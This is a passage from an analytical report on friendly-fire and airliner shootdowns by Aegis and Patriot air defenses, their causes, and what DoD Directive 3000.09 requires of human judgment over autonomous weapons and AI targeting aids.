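Fogarty also suggests that the coordinator may have made a simpler mistake by confusing range with altitude, or by calling out ranges that others heard as altitudes. According to Crist, the reported descent was 1,000 feet per mile, which is exactly the rate that would appear if someone took a range falling from 11 miles to 10 and then 9 for thousands of feet. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, but its recorded altitude at that range was 12,950 feet.

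Several crew members remembered 7,800 feet, and Fogarty traces one of those memories to the wrecked airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit. Three others supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe doubted they had reached it independently. It is hard to tell how much of this testimony describes what people saw before the launch.

### The reused track number

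A mix-up over track numbers is another possible explanation for the reports of descent. Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474. The frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis matched the two reports, kept 4131 and dropped 4474. About three minutes later a British warship used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles to the southeast.

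*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes a theory based on evidence gathered by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway. A sailor on Vincennes may have asked about track number 4474, thinking it still belonged to the airliner, and received information about an American aircraft descending to land on a carrier.

Fogarty concludes that no track mix-up of this kind occurred, because no two aircraft shared the number 4131 during the engagement. That doesn't rule out Dotterway's theory, which concerns track 4474. Fogarty's timeline shows that one operator called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, though its recorded speed was about 385.

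The timing counts against the theory. Aegis dropped 4474 for good about 40 seconds after that operator looked at it, apparently before the reports of descent that reached Rogers. The coordinator remembered the airliner's number changing, so he, at least, probably wasn't confused by it. The reused number may explain the wrong speed, but confusion between range and altitude better explains the reports of descent.

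### Would correct information have stopped the shot?

Anyone applying this case to AI target recommendation must first determine whether accurate information would have stopped Rogers from firing. Fogarty thinks Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crist thinks the last report that the aircraft was descending "may have been pivotal." Crowe thinks correcting that report probably would not have settled the matter, because a climbing aircraft at that altitude could still have attacked. He also argues that without the F-14 label, the track would have remained an assumed enemy, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

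If Fogarty is right, there is a case for more automation. When some of his findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Pentagon sources blamed overwrought sailors who had misread the radar data. On that reading, the error arose among the people who relayed information from the computer to the captain. Software could have sent him the altitude directly, or warned him that a track labeled as a descending F-14 was climbing and sending a Mode 3 code. The tapes are strong evidence for this view because they accurately recorded the climb, which the crew of the Sides also saw independently.

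A computer that recommended targets would have needed criteria, and the Navy's criteria suggested that the aircraft was attacking. It came from an airfield with fighters, flew toward the ship during a battle and did not answer. A program that weighed those facts as Crowe did could have recommended firing even with the correct altitude. The case therefore supports giving commanders a machine's measurements more than it supports giving them its conclusions. The Tornado shootdown supports the same caution, because the Patriot crew needed to doubt the computer's conclusion.

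A second policy argument is for *redesigning what people see*. Aegis could not show altitude in real time on the large screens that Rogers and his advisers used. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small readout. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA in the 1970s, told Ding that he had fought unsuccessfully for an indicator showing how fast altitude was changing. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and an IFF gate that followed the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Richard Pew, who testified to Congress for the American Psychological Association, said designers decided what to automate before they understood how operators would work with the system. In the same weeks, the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* suggested that some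 military technology might be overwhelming people's ability to manage it.

Crist makes the best counterargument, which is that Rogers's air-warfare adviser had a readout directly in front of him and could have checked the altitude with a quick look. The crew had also used the same equipment to report range and altitude correctly until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. But a combat display has to work for people who are frightened and distracted, so the fact that the adviser could have checked it is weak evidence that it was well designed.

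The argument about displays implies that an AI targeting aid should show the evidence behind a label. The F-14 tag rested on a single momentary IFF reply, but it looked the same on the large screen as a well-established identification. A better display would show when the label appeared, what it depended on and which later data contradicted it. Ding also argues that Aegis should have alerted operators when it changed a track number. More broadly, he blames the way the military buys and develops software.

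A third possibility is to *constrain the decision to engage*, which makes most sense if Rogers's own conduct created much of the danger. He took the ship toward the boats at high speed and into Iranian waters, and was in a gunfight near an active airport when the airliner took off. He had also reorganized his team so that the officer he trusted most on air defense sat beside him and handled radio reports to headquarters, while a less experienced officer took over the air-defense console. Crist thinks this removed a check on the information reaching Rogers, but that Rogers couldn't reasonably have foreseen that.

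The official judgments favor Rogers. On the day of the shootdown, President Reagan called it "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988). Fogarty later found that Rogers had acted prudently and within the rules of engagement, and Crowe assigned Iran the principal responsibility because he believed it had started the surface fight. Rogers also held fire at 20 miles, although he had permission to shoot, because the ship had detected no fighter radar. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, officials faulted a Commander Lustig for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. Yet a memorandum in another copy of Fogarty's report shows that the Defense Secretary ordered Crist to withdraw the one administrative censure Crist had reported.

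The rules of engagement required positive identification before a ship could attack, except when an aircraft showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. Rogers inferred hostile intent partly from the F-14 label and the reported descent. The exception therefore let him act on information that an identification requirement should have tested. Crowe thought Rogers was entitled to suspect the aircraft until someone proved it harmless, and wrote that "the proof never came."

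The captain of Sides, by contrast, thought the aircraft was no threat, partly because an F-14 had limited ability to attack ships and partly because this aircraft was emitting no radar signals. Rogers's team also knew about the missing signals, but reasoned that an F-14 could attack with its radar off. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Sides was not fighting the boats and the aircraft was heading for Vincennes. Still, it suggests that a captain could hear the F-14 report and decide not to shoot.

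Applying this argument to AI would mean limiting when a commander may fire on a recommendation, however good the recommendation is. A rule might require independent evidence of identity, or forbid commanders from treating radio silence as evidence of hostile intent. Such limits are risky because a captain who waits for better evidence gives a real attacker more time, and the Navy had said in its orders for the Gulf that it did not intend to absorb a first attack. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement, and instead asked for airliners to climb to at least 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf.

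### Aegis did not recommend the attack

Crowe points out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. People on Vincennes chose the F-14 label and entered it. One automatic identification rule was active that morning, but it applied to aircraft flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, and the airliner was far too slow. The nearest thing to machine advice in Fogarty's timeline is a 10:18 entry recording that the system designated the track "tactically significant," with no explanation of the criteria. That designation might draw an operator's attention, but it is much weaker than a recommendation to attack.

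The launch was also manual, and rather clumsy. An operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a radar to guide the missiles, but the system rejected the requests because the officer at the air-defense console had not completed the authorization. That officer repeatedly pressed "engage" when he needed to select a weapon first. He found the right button three seconds after Rogers turned the key. The safeguards made the crew complete the steps in order but did not check whether they had identified the target correctly.

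So the case is poor evidence of automation bias. The adviser beside Rogers explained his mistake by saying that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he trusted. He needed to rely on the machine more, at least for altitude. That is weak support for AI recommendations, because we can infer little from it about how he would have treated a computer that offered opinions as well as measurements.

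Ding argues, more narrowly and soundly, that militaries will implement AI as software and so should learn from earlier failures of complicated software and its displays. A mistaken label on a shared screen can mislead a crew whether a sailor typed it or a model produced it. But an AI aid that ranks targets or recommends strikes adds a source of advice that Rogers did not have. If Aegis had displayed "probable airliner," he might have held fire, or he might have acknowledged the message and fired anyway, as he did after his own crew's warning.

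## Was the cause the crew, the organization or the software?

The sailors on Vincennes reported that a climbing airliner was descending, and the Patriot crews fired at friendly jets. If the main fault lay with those individuals, a military could discipline them and carry on as before. Researchers who have studied the accidents mostly reject that explanation, but they disagree about the cause. Some blame how each service trained its crews and told them to use the equipment. Others think that systems this fast and complicated will sometimes produce accidents whoever runs them. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, blames how the Pentagon buys software. A defense ministry would spend its money on training if it accepted the first explanation, but would start by rewriting its contracts if it accepted Ding's.

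### Similar machines in two services

Patriot and Aegis look like a natural experiment because they have the same firing modes but different services operate them. Kahn and colleagues use the pair to argue that an organization can build automation bias into its procedures. In their account, the Army favored automation. It made automatic engagement the default and trained crews by drill, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 war discouraged doubt. Operators ended up "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question," in the words of an analysis that Kahn and colleagues quote.

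The Navy tended to rely on people. It divided the work of identifying a track among several sailors, and its 1991 training manual, which warns of faulty IFF, also places the responsibility on the sailors. The manual tells them that their training never ends and that they should practice until their actions become "almost second nature." Kahn and colleagues also list certification, in which a service decides whether a crew is fit to operate a weapon, among the choices that can build in bias, but they describe no difference between the Army's certification and the Navy's.

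This comparison is weaker than it looks. Much of the evidence about the Army comes from people investigating accidents, who were looking for bad habits. Much of the evidence about the Navy comes from its training manual, which describes what instructors wanted sailors to do. The manual dates from three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it can't show what that crew had learned. Actions that become second nature also sound rather like the result of the drills that critics faulted the Army for.

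The two services also had different missions and different amounts of space for crew. The Army chose its default with ballistic missiles in mind, and even Hawley accepts automatic fire against those. Three soldiers work in Patriot's shelter, while a cruiser has a room of specialists, so some of the difference in staffing may reflect space more than opinions of automation.

Kahn and colleagues also wrongly state that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, and they treat the Vincennes shootdown as an example of harmful bias *against* automation. Aegis could not identify an aircraft's type, so the crew had no such identification to reject.

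Their main recommendation, that organizations review their rules whenever the technology or the mission changes, still holds despite these problems. Such a review before the 2003 invasion might have caught the mismatch between Patriot's rules and the war in Iraq. They claim only that the Navy's approach carries different risks, not that it is safe.

### Normal accidents and high-reliability organizations

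In the 1980s the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies make accidents "normal," meaning unavoidable in the long run, not frequent. These technologies are *complex*, so their parts interact in ways that operators can't fully foresee, and *tightly coupled*, so one event leads to the next before anyone has time to step in.

As *Machine Failing* summarizes the theory, these two properties require opposite kinds of command, and an organization can't fully provide both. Tight coupling requires central authority because a small mishap can grow into a disaster while people are still conferring, whereas complexity requires local authority because only the people close to the problem understand it.

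Commanders faced both sides of this dilemma in 2003. The battery that shot down the Tornado had too little contact with headquarters. The later ban on firing without permission didn't leave crews enough freedom to stop a ballistic missile in time.

Researchers who study *high-reliability organizations* are more hopeful. They began with aircraft carriers, whose crews do dangerous work with very few accidents, and found similar habits among submariners. People in these organizations learn from failures and defer to whoever has the most expertise. They also move authority up or down the chain of command as the situation requires, which directly answers Perrow's dilemma. Some scholars have proposed such organizations as a model for managing autonomous weapons.

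Ding points out that much of this research covers operations outside combat, where commanders could keep other goals from compromising safety. A carrier crew that sees something wrong can usually stop launching aircraft. An air-defense crew that holds fire may spare a friendly pilot, but if the target is a missile, the people under it are in more danger.

Hawley draws on both ways of thinking. Like Perrow, he expects people supervising fast automation to fail some of the time. But he also wants crews like those in a high-reliability organization, with long practice and the confidence to question a label. The two positions are compatible if training can reduce accidents but not eliminate them. How far it can reduce them is an open question.

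### Ding's case against both theories

Ding thinks both schools start too late because they study a weapon after the military has received it, when engineers have already made most of the decisions that affect safety. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps, according to which 70 to 90 percent of such decisions are made at the concept stage.

The Pentagon has typically bought software by the *waterfall model*. Officials specify the requirements, and contractors then design, build, test and deliver the system in that order. Users comment mostly at the end, when changes are expensive. Ding traces accidents to this sequence in three ways:

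- Engineers who rarely hear from users design confusing controls. Hawley remembers an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army had already paid for it, so soldiers got it anyway.
- Engineers also misjudge how crews will use the system. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error had grown while the computer ran continuously. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without a reboot.
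- When tests do reveal a hazard, fixing it may cost too much. Testers had seen that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault by 2003 or told operators about it in training.

Three of his four main cases are accidents. For the Vincennes case, he interviewed Matt Jaffe, the RCA engineer who had wanted a better altitude display. Jaffe said the Navy reviewed the Aegis software specification and then came back for "one meeting of a few hours." Government auditors had also found the Aegis tests unrealistic, because crews could predict the type of attack and roughly where and when it would come. The auditors published their report three weeks after the shootdown but did their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight did not shape what people told them.

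For Patriot, Ding relies heavily on the IFF problems that the Army had seen in exercises and never properly fixed.

In the third accident, which did not involve a weapon, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into an oil tanker near Singapore in August 2017, and ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode that let several stations take over the steering. The crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The ship had touch screens where older ships had mechanical throttles, and the people modernizing the system had not consulted the Navy's human factors specialists. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

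Ding's fourth case, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, is a success. The U.S. Air Force scheduled the flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house development unit, which works in short cycles with constant feedback from users. The surge in flights overloaded the software, but within 12 hours the engineers had made several fixes while talking to its users.

Ding disagrees with Perrow's followers, arguing that most of these failures were neither novel nor unexpected because somebody already knew about the flaw. He concedes that the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown fits their theory better, because Patriot radars working close together produced a false missile track that developers would have struggled to foresee.

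He argues against the high-reliability school that even a superb crew can't make up for a bad display or a wrong label in the minute or so it has to decide. The McCain case supports his argument more neatly. Experienced operators in high-reliability organizations sometimes work around official procedures to keep a system safe. The captain of the McCain, however, had grown used to backup mode partly because he didn't understand some of the automated functions, and his workaround removed safeguards that designers had built in.

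Ding is right that official inquiries tend to overlook developers. He counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the Fogarty report and none to RCA, which built Aegis. His argument that waterfall development causes accidents is weaker. Patriot and Aegis both came out of waterfall projects, as did most American military software of the period, so the waterfall model can't explain why one weapon has a worse record than another. To support his claim, he would need to know how many waterfall systems ran safely for decades. The Kabul case adds only a little evidence, because it covers 17 days of scheduling flights and nobody was trying to tell friends from enemies.

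His argument also has trouble with a test he sets himself. He writes that strong evidence for the theory would be an accident caused by a known flaw that came from the development process, did not add complexity, and could not have been addressed by more training. Patriot's confusion of aircraft with anti-radiation missiles doesn't meet the last condition, since instructors could have warned operators about it. Even at Dhahran, a standing order to reboot the computer regularly might have saved the soldiers.

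Ding quotes Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares in support, but they spread the blame more widely. They trace the crews' failures to earlier decisions by trainers and unit commanders as well as by software engineers and testers.

### USS Gettysburg fires on its own side

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. People on the cruiser had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, which Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the carrier's strike group. The first missile destroyed a jet seconds after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. Gettysburg carried the latest version of Aegis, according to the American Homefront Project (2025).

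The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later. The summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the carrier's group of ships, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning sailors did not speak up firmly enough when something looked wrong.

The details fit that diagnosis. Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the whole group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the other ships and took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that observers on the cruiser thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us," the officer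 running the battle watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

The equipment was unreliable too. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed repeatedly and was down for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF displayed stale information or failed to match replies to tracks, and the sailors on duty didn't know it wasn't working. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. The group's radar plane was having trouble with its radar.

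Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. This fits poorly with the idea that the Navy teaches its crews to doubt the machine. The 1991 manual had told sailors to suspect their IFF, but this crew either never received that warning or stopped following it during a night of combat. The manual's fallback rule of treating a silent contact as an enemy is especially dangerous on a ship with faulty IFF, because the crew can then learn nothing about an aircraft from its silence.

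People made the final decision, and investigators blamed the captain most. They concluded that he had lost track of the situation, that his team had failed to help him recover, and that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. The Navy removed him in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who signed off on the investigation, also blamed himself for failing to assess the risk that had built up in the group.

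Neither the Navy's summary nor the accounts in The War Zone and Air Force Times say whether a sailor or an Aegis rule first labeled the jets as missiles. The case is therefore good evidence about a crew's reliance on faulty IFF and data links, but we can learn little from it about automatic classification.

Some of the evidence here also supports Ding. Navy officials told The War Zone that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the service had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting Aegis deficiencies. The Navy's summary mentions none of this, the kind of omission Ding complains about, although the investigators covered the faults at length. But more than 30 American warships took part in the fighting, and if the fault was fleet-wide, it can't by itself explain why Gettysburg was the ship that shot down a friendly jet. The ship's long separation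 from its group could better explain that, though with only one shootdown, the difference could also be bad luck.

Perrow's followers would point to the number of things that went wrong at once. The investigators concluded that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. That conclusion is consistent with Perrow's claim that some such combination of failures will eventually cause an accident.

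The Kuwaiti friendly-fire incident of March 2026 doesn't yet belong in this comparison. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss of three American jets during the war with Iran to Kuwaiti air defenses but gives no cause. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* say at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. If the sources are right, commentators who saw a repeat of 2003 were comparing a fighter pilot's actions with those of a Patriot battery.

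### What evidence would separate the explanations?

Each of these accidents had several causes, so another list of causes won't settle the argument. Researchers need to compare cases that differ in only one respect.

The Navy may already have some relevant data. If many of its ships fought with the same IFF fault, it could count how often each crew wrongly tagged a friendly aircraft and how often someone caught the error in time. If the ships that had trained most with their carriers caught many more errors, the organizational explanation would be much stronger. If training made little difference, the software would become a more likely cause. A simulator would allow a cleaner test, because Army and Navy crews could use the same display with the same false labels. This would separate the effects of the services' habits from those of their different weapons and missions.

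Testing Ding's theory requires dated fault reports. If sailors or soldiers complained about a flaw years before an accident and the contractor had no practical way to change the design, he has a strong case. If the complaints never left the unit, the organization failed first. The Gettysburg case fits the second description better, since investigators found that information about the failing systems did not properly reach senior commanders.

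Perrow's theory is the hardest to test, because almost any system looks complex and tightly coupled after it has failed. Analysts would have to rate systems on both properties before any accident, then see whether the high-scoring ones kept having accidents even with well-trained crews and well-designed displays. Shootdowns are too rare for this, so analysts would have to count near misses, which militaries seldom publish.

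In response to Gettysburg, the Navy began 15 training initiatives along with the software repairs. If friendly-fire incidents become rarer, it will be hard to tell which remedy worked.

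## What does Directive 3000.09 require of the human role?

The Pentagon's written policy on automated weapons was already twelve years old when USS Gettysburg fired at two American jets in December 2024. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, signed the original, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the rewrite, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is an internal order that binds the armed services, but it is not a law, so the department can change it without asking Congress.

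The central rule in both versions is that weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This is a requirement on the weapon's design, and it does not require anyone to approve a particular shot. Neither version defines "appropriate."

That vagueness was deliberate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the setting. Patriot's history partly supports this, since no fixed level of human involvement would suit both a missile salvo and a single doubtful track in friendly airspace. But violations are hard to prove when a rule's key word is undefined, so most of the protection has to come from the directive's more specific requirements.

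### Which category do Patriot and Aegis fall into?

The directive sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target.

- A *semi-autonomous* weapon is one intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- An *autonomous* weapon, once someone activates it, can select and engage targets with no further human action.
- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

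Patriot is a semi-autonomous weapon in semi-automatic mode and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode. Aegis is likewise semi-autonomous in Auto SM mode and operator-supervised autonomous in Auto-Special. For approval purposes, the 2023 version of the directive treats a weapon with both kinds of mode as autonomous, so a crew does not change Patriot's category by switching modes.

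In a semi-autonomous weapon, the computer may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, rank them and time the shot, as long as an operator keeps control of the decision to select. By this definition, a person selected the Tornado in 2003, because the crew chose to fire at it. The computer had already labeled it an anti-radiation missile, but the definition does not depend on how much that label determined the crew's decision.

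An Aegis doctrine that fires automatically at any track with a certain speed and height is autonomous, even though the crew chose those values. This is because the directive's 2023 glossary limits a "specific target group" to something like one particular formation of tanks and excludes general classes and types of target. The glossary states this exclusion outright, although Just Security treats it as something readers might infer from the examples. Just Security raises a sounder concern about drones that an operator sends against a formation of tanks. If the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, the directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt them one by one.

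A weapon's category also depends partly on how its owner intends to use it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the defense company Anduril. It can apparently carry out a whole attack by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator made the final decision on each target. Such a drone can count as semi-autonomous if the military intends to use it only that way. The F/A-18 shootdown is a reason to be careful with safeguards that exist only in procedure, since by Hawley's account one routine order took the launchers off standby.

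### Ships and bases get an exemption

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before units receive them. In the 2023 version, the Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both decisions, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. Before development, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment and that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, stop or ask for instructions. Before fielding, they check that the training and displays have worked in tests and that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it misbehaves.

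Weapons like Patriot and Aegis usually don't need this review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases and crewed ships or vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks," meaning attacks that leave almost no time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. The ordinary requirements for testing, training and displays still apply.

There are good reasons for the exemption. People on the ship or base will die if the defense is too slow, an operator is there to stop a bad shot, and militaries have decades of experience with these weapons. But in 2003 the Patriot crews believed they were in exactly the situation the exemption describes. An exemption for emergencies does not protect against a system that falsely reports one, and senior reviewers might have asked how often that would happen.

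The limits on targets would not have helped either. The 2012 text barred supervised defenses from selecting humans as targets, and the 2023 text restricts them to materiel, or military equipment. A combat jet is presumably materiel even with a crew aboard, and Patriot had labeled both jets as missiles anyway.

The 2023 rewrite also widened the exemption to cover networked defenses in which the weapon is not at the base it protects, and the defense of drones and uncrewed vessels on operations. The second change is harder to justify, because people may die if a crew holds fire to protect a possible friendly aircraft, while an uncrewed boat that holds fire risks only the boat. Larry Lewis bases his proposal to let machines wait for a better look on this difference. The exemption does not forbid waiting, but it lets an uncrewed boat's defenses skip the senior review, as it does a destroyer's.

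### Would the rules have prevented the accidents?

The table sets some of the directive's requirements beside accidents they might have prevented. The entries marked 2023 are new in the rewrite.

| Requirement | Accident | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Test under realistic conditions and look for unexpected behavior | Patriot labels the Tornado a missile | Only if someone acted on the results; testers had already seen this fault |
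| Make displays easy for trained operators to understand | Vincennes crew reports that a climbing airliner is descending | Probably, though the correct altitude might not have stopped the captain |
| Show which actions belong to the operator and which to the system (2023) | A readiness order launches missiles at an F/A-18 | Probably, if the director was looking at the display |
| Certify that operators have trained to exercise judgment | Patriot crews learn by rote drills | Yes, if the training included false labels |
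| Watch for changes in the operating environment that call for new tests (2023) | Patriot meets few missiles and thousands of friendly flights in Iraq | Yes, if someone had acted before the invasion |
| Give feedback on the system's status | Gettysburg's crew doesn't know its IFF has failed | It should have, but the rule was already in force |

The 2012 text required new tests after changes to the system, and the 2023 text also requires the services to monitor for changes in the conditions around it. The added requirement is especially relevant to the 2003 war, when the mix of aircraft and missiles made Patriot's labels less trustworthy even though the software had not changed. Neither a test against a heavy missile attack nor a check run only after code changes would have revealed this problem.

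The Gettysburg accident is the closest thing to a real test of the directive, which covers the use of weapons as well as their design. Both versions require that operators get feedback on whether the system is working, yet the cruiser's crew trusted a faulty IFF. The accident shows that a requirement can be in force for twelve years and still not be met at a crew's console. Engineers designed Aegis decades before 2012, and a policy can't easily change a design already in service. One accident can't show that the directive has failed overall, since nobody has counted the accidents it may have prevented.

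The 2023 rewrite also takes a more realistic view of testing. The 2012 version said testing and training would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version asks for "sufficient confidence." Under the new version, minimizing failure means reducing the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still doing the mission, which rules out seeking perfect safety by never firing. The Air Force came close to that approach in 2003, when it withdrew Patriot's authority to fire. The directive gives no number for an acceptable level and leaves the Pentagon's research chief to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

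### Did the accidents shape the text?

The directive's text does not show that the accidents led to these rules. Neither version mentions Patriot, Aegis or any shootdown, and the 2012 version cites only other Pentagon policies. When the Department of Defense announced the rewrite in 2023, it cited advances in technology, changes in the department and in the world, and its own requirement to reissue directives within set periods.

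The strongest link between the Patriot shootdowns and the 2012 directive is Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the directive. His preface to Hawley's paper shows that he took the shootdowns seriously, but he wrote it in 2017, so it is weak evidence of what the drafters were thinking in 2012.

The exemption for ships and bases describes the job of Patriot, Aegis and similar defenses so closely that the drafters almost certainly had them in mind. That would mean the existing weapons influenced the policy, but not necessarily that their accidents did. The rules on testing, training and displays resemble lessons from those accidents, but the public evidence doesn't show that the accidents prompted them. Engineers would want most of these rules for any complicated weapon, so the drafters could have written them without knowing about the Tornado.

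### Is this more than "positive human control"?

Hawley complained that "positive human control," the older standard for Patriot, was undefined and changed little in practice. The directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment," is just as vague, but the directive attaches duties to it. The services must certify that operators have trained to exercise judgment, and must periodically review whether operators understand the limits of the system's autonomy. An inspector can check whether a service did these things. But a service could still certify crews who had passed rote drills, and the Army had many such crews in 2003.

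Human Rights Watch wants a treaty against weapons that lack meaningful human control, the stricter standard in the international debate. It has long objected that officials can waive the directive's senior review and that a department's policy is no substitute for binding law. The directive does let the deputy defense secretary waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version did not let that waiver cover the legal review. The 2023 version dropped this limit, although another part of the directive, which the waiver does not cover, still requires legal reviews.

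The 2023 definitions also replace the 2012 term "human operator" with "operator." This does not let one machine supervise another, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon office responsible for the rewrite, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). A second Breaking Defense article described the longer text, with its flowchart and new working group, as a help to officials who had struggled to work out what the policy required. On this view, the directive is useful mainly because it gives program managers a known path to approval, with checks along the way.

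Horowitz defended the text again in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. He said its drafters had made it adaptable to new technology, and that he was not very worried about a revision because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. His trust has some basis, since no commander wants a weapon that shoots down friendly aircraft. But the Army had the same incentive before 2003 and still went to war with a fault that had shown up in exercises. Horowitz also wants Congress to write into law that people have the central role in decisions about force.

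The text of Directive 3000.09 does not support a Pentagon official's statement to NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop." The directive defines autonomous weapons as those that need no further action from an operator, exempts some of them from senior review, and sets out how officials can approve the rest.

### A targeting aid can fall outside the directive

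Patriot's computer labels and ranks tracks, and the directive covers that software because it is part of the weapon. A separate program at a headquarters might do the same job, ranking possible targets for an officer who reads the list and orders a strike by an aircraft whose own equipment had no part in the choice. That program is a decision-support system, software that recommends but leaves the decision to a person, and the directive may not apply to it at all.

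The 2023 text excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems." The 2012 text also dealt only with weapon systems, but it didn't list this exclusion. Lawyers could still argue that a program that ranks targets is part of a weapon system, because the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate Pentagon dictionary. Whether the directive covers such a program may therefore depend on where the software runs and how the Pentagon bought it.

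The directive's 2023 text requires special tests for AI inside weapon systems, including a test of whether engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data, and it applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI to those weapons. NOTUS goes too far in reporting that the directive does not cover the use and testing of AI, because the gap concerns only AI outside weapon systems.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing this gap by treating the software as a weapon system in its own right. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, not what it is made of, but officials tend to picture a drone or a missile. In modern war, CSIS argues, software increasingly combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike, and it will soon be able to do so without an operator. Software that does all this selects and engages targets in the directive's sense. CSIS would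 therefore define an autonomous weapon as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or commands one.

This argument is persuasive for software that can order a strike by itself, since it would be odd to review a drone carefully but ignore the program that tells a thousand drones what to hit. But the proposed definition would not cover the headquarters program in the example, because an officer still orders each strike. CSIS seems to want the directive to cover more than its definition does, since it also writes that any agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction" would fall within the directive. That wording would probably cover a targeting aid, but it might also cover software that schedules fuel deliveries.

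A simpler change would be to extend the semi-autonomous category, which already includes finding, identifying and ranking targets, to separate software that does the same things. This software would still not need senior review, because a person selects the targets, but it would need realistic testing, a display that operators understand, and users with certified training. These requirements best match what went wrong with Patriot.

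The boundary may soon matter more. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports on an April 2026 revision of the military's targeting doctrine. The revision describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." Hawley thinks people handle this arrangement, called supervisory control, very poorly. The doctrine also mentions "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not include such guidelines. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always in the loop for critical decisions.

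### The 2026 order to revise the directive

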